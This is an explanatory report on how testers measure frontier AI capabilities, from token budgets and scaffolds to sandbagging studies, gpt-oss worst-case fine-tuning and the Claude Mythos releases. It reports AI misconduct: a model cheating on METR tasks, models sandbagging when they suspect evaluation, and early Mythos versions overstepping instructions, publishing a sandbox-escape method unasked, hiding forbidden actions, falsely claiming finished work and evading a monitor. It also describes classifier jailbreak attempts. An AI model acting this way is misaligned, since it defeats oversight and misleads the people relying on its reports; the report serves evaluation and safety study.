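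Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the comparison, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found more support for the prediction in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, where the gain from an elaborate harness tended to shrink as models got stronger, though not steadily. Its explanation is that a very weak model can't use a complicated harness and a very strong one hardly needs it.

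Both results could be right. A strong model has little to gain on repairs it can already make with simple tools, but it may have a lot to gain on tasks at the edge of its ability. Tests for a capability threshold usually involve tasks at that edge, because the company runs them to find out whether the model has just become able to do something. A company therefore shouldn't expect the problem to go away as its models improve.

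Adding features to a harness doesn't reliably raise a model's score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o solved between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent of a set of software tasks depending on the harness, and that a harness's complexity doesn't predict how well it works. For recent Claude and Gemini models, the developers' own scores were 2 to 4 points above the best results with open-source harnesses. Developers seem to know how to get the best performance from their own models, so outside testers do better with the developer's help.

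### The token budget

Testers also decide when an agent has to stop. They usually set a budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A small budget keeps a test cheap, but the agent may run out before it finishes a task it could have done with more tokens.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes private hacking tests in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Older models mostly stopped improving at small budgets, so testing them with small budgets had understated their ability only slightly. Models from November 2025 onwards kept finding solutions as the budget grew, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only after it rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average attempt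 at the largest budget cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. A reliable estimate of a model's ability costs much more in total because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each, but a criminal with one target doesn't need such an estimate.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling in the example adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would need another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

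Small token budgets distort results most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. At an 80 per cent success rate, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 per cent faster at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

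The effect isn't the same everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of this work, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets on five tests that didn't involve hacking.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
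| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

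The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems. The table shows small gains in software engineering because it starts from the top of the usual range, where most of the improvement has already happened. AISI's summary starts from 1 million tokens and reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two tests. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, even from a very small budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

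McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback after each answer on whether that answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget, from 8.3 points to 15.5.

Whether it is fair to allow a model many attempts and count only the best depends on how the model would be used. A hacking test should probably allow repeated attempts with feedback, because an intruder can see at once whether an attack has worked and can try again if it hasn't. A medical test that credits the model for the best of ten diagnoses would overstate its value as an adviser, because a patient who receives all ten can't tell which one is right.

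### Scoring and cheating

A model's score can also depend on how testers treat cheating when they score the attempts. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model tested in the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon (the length of task the model completes half the time) in three ways.

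| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard method counts a cheated task as a failure, which understates the model's ability if the model could also have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success overstates the ability, at least for ordinary software work. Leaving out cheated tasks removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extends beyond 11,000 hours.

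METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. This is weaker support for a decision about a threshold than a test result, because a trend would not predict a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

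If a model meant to find software flaws cheats by exploiting a flaw in the test, it has failed the task but shown some of the ability our company's testers wanted to measure. If they recorded only a failure, they would lose that evidence.

Tests can also have too few hard tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks takes a person 12 hours. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with the small budget. More elicitation can't raise a score that is near the maximum, so a small gain there isn't evidence that the testers have found everything the model can do.

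METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports the results and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says models did less well where success takes judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

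Low scores on tasks such as designing evaluations are harder to interpret than low scores in programming. A tester can let an agent try to break into a system a hundred times and check each attempt automatically, but a person has to read each evaluation an agent proposes. Finding out whether a better prompt or a larger budget would have helped therefore takes far more work.

### What academic papers test

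Researchers outside specialised testing bodies often put much less effort into elicitation, and many test models that others have already overtaken. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This shortfall was growing by about 4 points a year.

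The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers also used an AI model to read the papers, and could check only a small sample of its work against other models.

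In the audit, only 21.2 per cent of the full articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether reasoning was on. About half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader may conclude that AI can't diagnose a disease when the researchers showed only that an older model failed to, perhaps with reasoning off and no tools. The audit doesn't establish that a newer model would have succeeded, but our company shouldn't treat a published failure as evidence that its own model is safe.

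### When a test result limits the risk

Every result so far is a lower bound on what the model can do, but a company deciding whether to release it needs an upper bound on the harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, explains when testing can provide one. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, describes four steps. The company first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hospital networks that users break into. It then builds test tasks that resemble the harmful activity, or easier parts of it, and elicits the best performance it can from the model. Finally, it uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the harm it chose to measure.

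In the elicitation step, a red team stands in for the users the company is worried about. If the red team is at least as capable as those users and still can't get the model to do serious harm, the users probably can't either. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are likely to be more skilled.

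This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's point that tests can't prove the absence of a capability, because the model may have an ability that neither the contractors nor the terrorists can bring out. The company has only established a limit on what one group of people can do with the model. It has to make the comparison again for every other group, and a hundred contractors would be a poor substitute for a state intelligence agency.

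The red team has to match the strongest realistic user in equipment as well as skill. If attackers can build their own harnesses, testing with one standard harness isn't enough. If an attacker would readily spend $1,000 on one target, the red team has to spend at least that much on an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, while results at small budgets show how accessible an ability is to people with less money.

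Substitution works much less well when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. The red team then has to estimate what the model might do in real use that it didn't do in the test, perhaps because it was sandbagging.

The other condition is that neither the model nor its surroundings change. Redwood Research limits its argument to such deployments, since a test can't cover tools that nobody has invented yet. Even a fall in prices can make a result out of date. In AISI's example, the model reached 30 per cent success with 50 million tokens. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same money would buy 500 million, or about 3.3 more doublings. If each doubling still added 5.4 percentage points, success would rise to about 48 per cent without any change to the model.

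A real deployment changes over time, so the company has to divide it into short periods, treat it as fixed within each one, and test again at the start of the next. It can give its red team each new scaffold or training method that researchers publish. As long as the weights stay on its own servers, it can respond to a bad result by adding a filter or withdrawing access.

The objection is that some releases can't be withdrawn, while methods keep improving. After a company publishes a model's weights, its red team can keep testing, but a bad result comes too late to change who has the model. Redwood Research accepts that no developer can assemble a red team that represents the whole machine-learning research community. The remaining option is to forecast the improvements and include them all in the safety margin before release.

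In the earlier example, the model scored 30 against a threshold of 40, and better methods added 4 points a month. A margin of 8 points and a test every two months were enough while the model stayed on the company's own servers. If the company published the weights and the improvement continued at that pace, the model would reach the threshold in two and a half months. The company would need a margin of 48 points to cover one year. That is more than the threshold, so even a model that failed on every practice server would not qualify for release under ordinary safeguards.

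## Fine-tuning as a test of hidden and refused capabilities

A margin of 48 points is a guess at how much other people will improve a model after its release. A company can replace part of that guess with a measurement by making some of those improvements first, mainly by fine-tuning the model as hard as it can. This only helps if fine-tuning brings out abilities that prompts miss. Researchers can't check that on an ordinary model because nobody knows its full ability, so they have built models with a known ability and then hidden it.

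### Models locked with a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated the poor answers of a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to get the good answers back without the password. They could tell how much each elicitation method had missed by comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password.

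Suppose a locked model solves 80 of 100 problems with the password and 30 without it. A method that raises the score from 30 to 55 recovers half the gap.

The models were small, with about seven billion weights. Their main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information to train on than a whole program. On explaining faults, fine-tuning on reference explanations left performance well below the level reached with the password. Performance came very close to that level when the examples were written by the specially trained model that the locked model had learned to imitate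 whenever it saw the password.

Fine-tuning could also unlock subjects that the examples didn't cover. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, examples from one helped unlock the other. But examples from a subject the researchers had never locked did little. A tester who suspects a model is hiding its skill at finding software flaws therefore needs good examples of that work, or of something else the model is hiding.

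Good examples for fine-tuning may not exist. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a weaker model's solutions, the locked models did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below their full ability, however many examples they saw. The researchers note that this result weakens the conclusions of an early test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on an earlier Claude's work. The result also supports Barnett and Thiergart's objection about methods that no human has discovered.

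Testers who can recognise a right answer but can't produce one can instead train the model by rewarding its correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults. It worked badly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. Our company could use this method because it can check whether a reported flaw is real by running the program, but only if its model occasionally finds one.

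### A lock that is harder to undo

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared more methods and added a stronger lock. The stronger lock is based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity, in this case whenever the password is missing. The paper tested both locks on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

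Two of the four methods changed only the text. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples into the prompt, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. The other two were steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, and fine-tuning.

On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden knowledge from both locks, though less easily from the stronger one. Combining methods helped, but steering failed. On the programming problems, only further training recovered the ability behind the stronger lock. A tester who could only write prompts would have found the dangerous knowledge but missed the programming skill. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

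Programming was easy to unlock in the 2024 experiments and hard in these, but the two results are compatible. A model can learn a lot from each whole program it trains on. But using a prompt to get a model to write a whole program correctly is probably harder than using one to get it to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question.

The verdict on steering has held up less well. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) used a different form of steering on eleven password-locked models and recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning does. On password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99 and 94 per cent of the gap for two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. The method still failed against the circuit-breaking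 lock, and the altered models didn't produce coherent text.

So a finding that an elicitation method doesn't work has the same weakness as a low test score, which is that someone may get better results a year later.

### What these locks can show about other models

When researchers test a method on a lock they built, failure proves that the method can miss an ability, but success shows only that it undoes that kind of lock. Le and colleagues found that hiding an ability by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning left different traces inside a model. Steering based on the trace from a prompted lock didn't work on a fine-tuned one, and the reverse also failed.

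They also built a less artificial lock, without a password, by rewarding a model for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model got 85 per cent of questions right in ordinary use and 4 per cent in apparent tests, and steering recovered 99 per cent of the difference. This lock is closer to the behaviour that worries testers. But the researchers knew what they had hidden, and they had the examples of the same model answering honestly that their method needs. A tester with an unfamiliar model may lack both that knowledge and those examples.

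Abilities hidden in other ways may also be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models can rely on a simple rule. They also trained the models to imitate a model that had practised the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also recovered full performance with one correct demonstration, but caution that abilities may be harder to elicit from models that deliberately underperform for their own goals than from locked models.

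The locks also leave out abilities that a model doesn't yet have, such as those it might gain from long further training or new tools. They represent only skills that the right prompt could reach. For a hosted model, which the company runs on its own computers, those are often the relevant skills, because most customers can only write prompts. Customers can do more if the company also sells fine-tuning. For open weights, it hardly matters whether training uncovers an old ability or teaches a new one, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power can do either.

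### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, however, that a determined attacker won't use the model as released. So before the release, they fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

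The researchers considered an attacker with technical skill, good data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

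Further training brought the refusal rate close to zero without much difficulty and without reducing the model's general ability. The effect was largest on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts' baseline of 20 per cent. A company that tested only the released version would have learned that the refusals worked, but not what the model could do without them.

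To interpret the scores, the researchers compared the model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the lower of the two capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests.

| Test of the fine-tuned model | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
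|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly ahead on one, level or slightly ahead on three |
| Biology, SecureBio's four tests | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points behind | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both at zero without hints | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and searching the web seldom helped the model. Its failures mostly came from ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

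Many of those failures might count as spurious under METR's guidelines, meaning that modest further work could fix them. Wallace and colleagues did try other methods, none of which added more than four points, but they list their simple scaffolds among the study's limits. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. The biology result seems firmer, because the researchers had a clearer idea of what more training could add in that field.

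### From the test to the release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The study was one factor in the decision to release.

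The case for the second conclusion became stronger during the testing because new open models came out. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1, then regarded as the best open model for comparison. Before OpenAI had finished, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released, and OpenAI found them competitive with its own model. Publishing its model would therefore add less to what people could already download.

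OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models, so their worst-case ability may be higher than the comparison suggests. If so, the comparison overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, which is an error on the cautious side. Without that fine-tuning, the study also gives no worst-case figure for any open model except OpenAI's own.

Comparing each release with the last can hide a gradual rise in danger. Suppose the threshold is 40, the best open model scores 30, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the fourth release scores 42. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

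Others thought the standard was too strict. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, attributes the approval partly to gpt-oss being less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. The commentary objects to keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks. A worst-case test can help establish whether the risks are speculative, and for gpt-oss the results supported release.

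### What the outside reviewers could check

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, examined the method and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review instead of a repeat of the experiment because few organisations outside the major AI companies could run one. SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model, but only OpenAI did the fine-tuning, so the reviewers could suggest any better training method OpenAI had missed but could not try it.

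METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and considered six urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six, including one to improve the training data for the weakest area of biology. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

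The argument for release depends on o3 being below the High threshold. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3. It isn't clear that o3 was far below that threshold, since it had already beaten the experts' baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. People outside OpenAI can see that gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, but not how far below the threshold it was.

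OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review left out attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights, which someone with far less money could then build on. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

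### Hosted models and open weights

For a hosted model, the safeguards are part of what the company releases. If our company's model can break into a hospital's network but its filters stop nearly every attempt, the filters belong in the safety case. Testers still measure what the model could do without them, but that result alone doesn't determine whether the release is safe. If the company releases the weights openly, the highest capability testers can elicit is the best estimate of what it is releasing.

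The difference changes the earlier calculation, which put the expected risk of release at 2.4 per cent by combining a risk of 0.5 per cent when the filter is working with one of 10 per cent during an occasional lapse. Once the weights are public, anyone can leave the filter out, so the company should use 10 per cent, however careful its staff are. Most of the gap between what the company can do safely and what it would do safely also disappears, because there is very little left for it to do well or badly after publication.

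*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the same contrast between two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and people found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, and it may not even learn that a downloaded copy has caused harm.

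A developer can build in some protection that survives publication by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by training the model in ways that make harmful fine-tuning harder. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so such training can at most increase the effort required. The evidence on filtering data is mixed. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Other researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, so the result may depend on how thoroughly the developer filters the data.

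OpenAI's test covers one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology in July 2025. If the estimates are right, open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026, and a worst-case test of those models would matter more than the gpt-oss test did.

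The later work on locked models doesn't fill this gap. Le and colleagues also used open models, but they measured how well they could recover a deliberately hidden ability, not how much harm an attacker could do after further training. Outsiders may also struggle to tell how thoroughly a developer has tested. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the way developers and testers carry out misuse assessments as frequently opaque. A developer that reports only that its open model refuses dangerous requests has tested a safeguard that any user can remove.

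## Claude Mythos: one model under different conditions of access

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can apply different safeguards to different users without changing the model's weights. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Date (2026) | Version | Who could use it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
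| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff | Monitoring, after a 24-hour review |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Defensive security work only |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | All customers | A weaker model answers requests in risky fields |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Selected partners | Safeguards against hacking lifted |
| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers at first, then some US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | US export controls |
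| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | All customers | As for Fable 5, but users may look for flaws in source code |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Some safeguards relaxed, depending on the programme |

The table covers three sets of weights. Mythos Preview is one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a second, and the 5.1 versions are two configurations of a third.

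### The review before internal use

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic had normally let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. But according to the Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026), the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours because a misaligned model might damage its systems.

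Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. They gave the model a week's worth of requests that employees had sent to coding agents, checked for sandbagging, and measured how well it could evade safeguards. They also tested a version with its awareness of being tested suppressed. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

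The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal the weights or the keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't done. Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test that was no longer useful, it stopped all similar tests, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. It posted an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes. In a test, it broke out of an isolated computer as instructed, but then published details of its method online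 without being asked. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts on tasks people had given it, not pursuing a goal of its own. The company also admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. The review was unlikely to reveal the risk. A test with 10,000 interactions has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. The serious incidents also tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, which a small group can't reproduce in large numbers in a day.

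### Why Anthropic withheld a general release

The review before internal use covered how the model would behave. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April mainly because of what users could do with it. With little human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, in many cases, turn flaws into working attacks.

Some of the older tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking puzzles in one set on every attempt. A test based on an old version of the Firefox browser was more informative. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had exploited the browser's flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four different flaws, while Opus could use only one. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so a success didn't amount to a complete attack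 on someone's computer.

Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment. The networks it broke into had weak security and no active defenders. But its results were still improving when it reached the token limit, so they are lower bounds, as in AISI's experiments with larger budgets.

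Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws and repair them. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, were used to detect hacking misuse but not to block it, because blocking would have stopped much of the partners' work. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on vetting the users, restricting what they could use the model for, and monitoring them to guard against hacking.

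### A restriction the policy did not require

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's frontier safety framework, which it had rewritten in February. Under the new version, Anthropic assessed four dangers:

- help with making known chemical and biological weapons;
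- help with making new ones;
- harmful actions by a misaligned model;
- the automation of research.

It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and that for new weapons it would remain low even after a general release.

Hacking isn't on this list. The policy also reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could cost billions of dollars without reaching that level. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much broader definition, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion of damage. So the company could consistently hold both that catastrophic risk, as its policy defines it, was low and that a general release would do too much harm.

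In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi finds it alarming that the policy didn't cover the danger behind such an important decision. He had already worried that hacking wasn't a major category in the new policy, and he notes that Anthropic knew about Mythos when it issued the policy. That criticism may be slightly unfair, since the early signs were of strong general ability and the company may not yet have known how good the model was at hacking. He is somewhat reassured that Anthropic held the model back anyway. He thinks safety depends on whether the company can be trusted to act sensibly, whatever its rules say.

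This is partly right. No list of thresholds can cover every danger, and a company that did only what its policy required could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone. But many companies are somewhere between these two cases. They mean well but are under pressure to release, and in such a company, employees who object can point to a written rule. Outsiders can also use the rule to see when the company has broken its word.

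In terms of the earlier formula for "can" and "would", the April decision proves that withholding a model was a practice available to Anthropic. It is also some evidence that Anthropic would do so again, but it is a single case, and Anthropic has not committed to repeating it. Nor did a commitment govern when the restriction would end. Anthropic had said only that it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Outside testers supplied some of the evidence about the safeguards, but Anthropic itself decided in June that they were good enough.

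### What separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but differ in the classifiers around them. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models adds a fourth area, the development of frontier AI models.

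Handing a request to a weaker model protects against misuse only if that model can't do the dangerous work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability for these high-risk requests. Ordinary users still get an answer, and according to Anthropic, more than 95 per cent of sessions never involve the weaker model. In those sessions, Fable is effectively as good as Mythos. The arrangement seems to preserve the model's benefits for most customers, but much less so for biologists, because Fable sends most biology requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones.

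Anyone who tested only Fable would badly underestimate what the underlying model can do. Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 in building attacks. Anthropic can also turn the safeguards for hacking and biology on or off separately. Glasswing partners get the model without the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the hacking safeguards but without the biology ones.

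Anthropic considers Mythos 5 without safeguards better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It writes that the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in biology and chemistry, but judges that the model falls short of the threshold for help with new weapons. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the policy defined that threshold as the ability to significantly help such actors make weapons that could cause far more destruction than past catastrophes.

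Anthropic had already faced this problem in April. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models gave significant help because they made people more productive. It explained that it had meant much greater help, such as constant access to a world-leading expert. By September, it described the threshold as the ability to replace rare expert talent. The new wording is clearer and may well be what Anthropic meant all along. But the company changed the wording after its models had started to meet the old version, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the threshold is only clearer or also higher.

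The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on the classifiers. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked requests. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing such techniques completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

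### The 18-day suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

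The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards, but it gave them no ability that attackers lacked.

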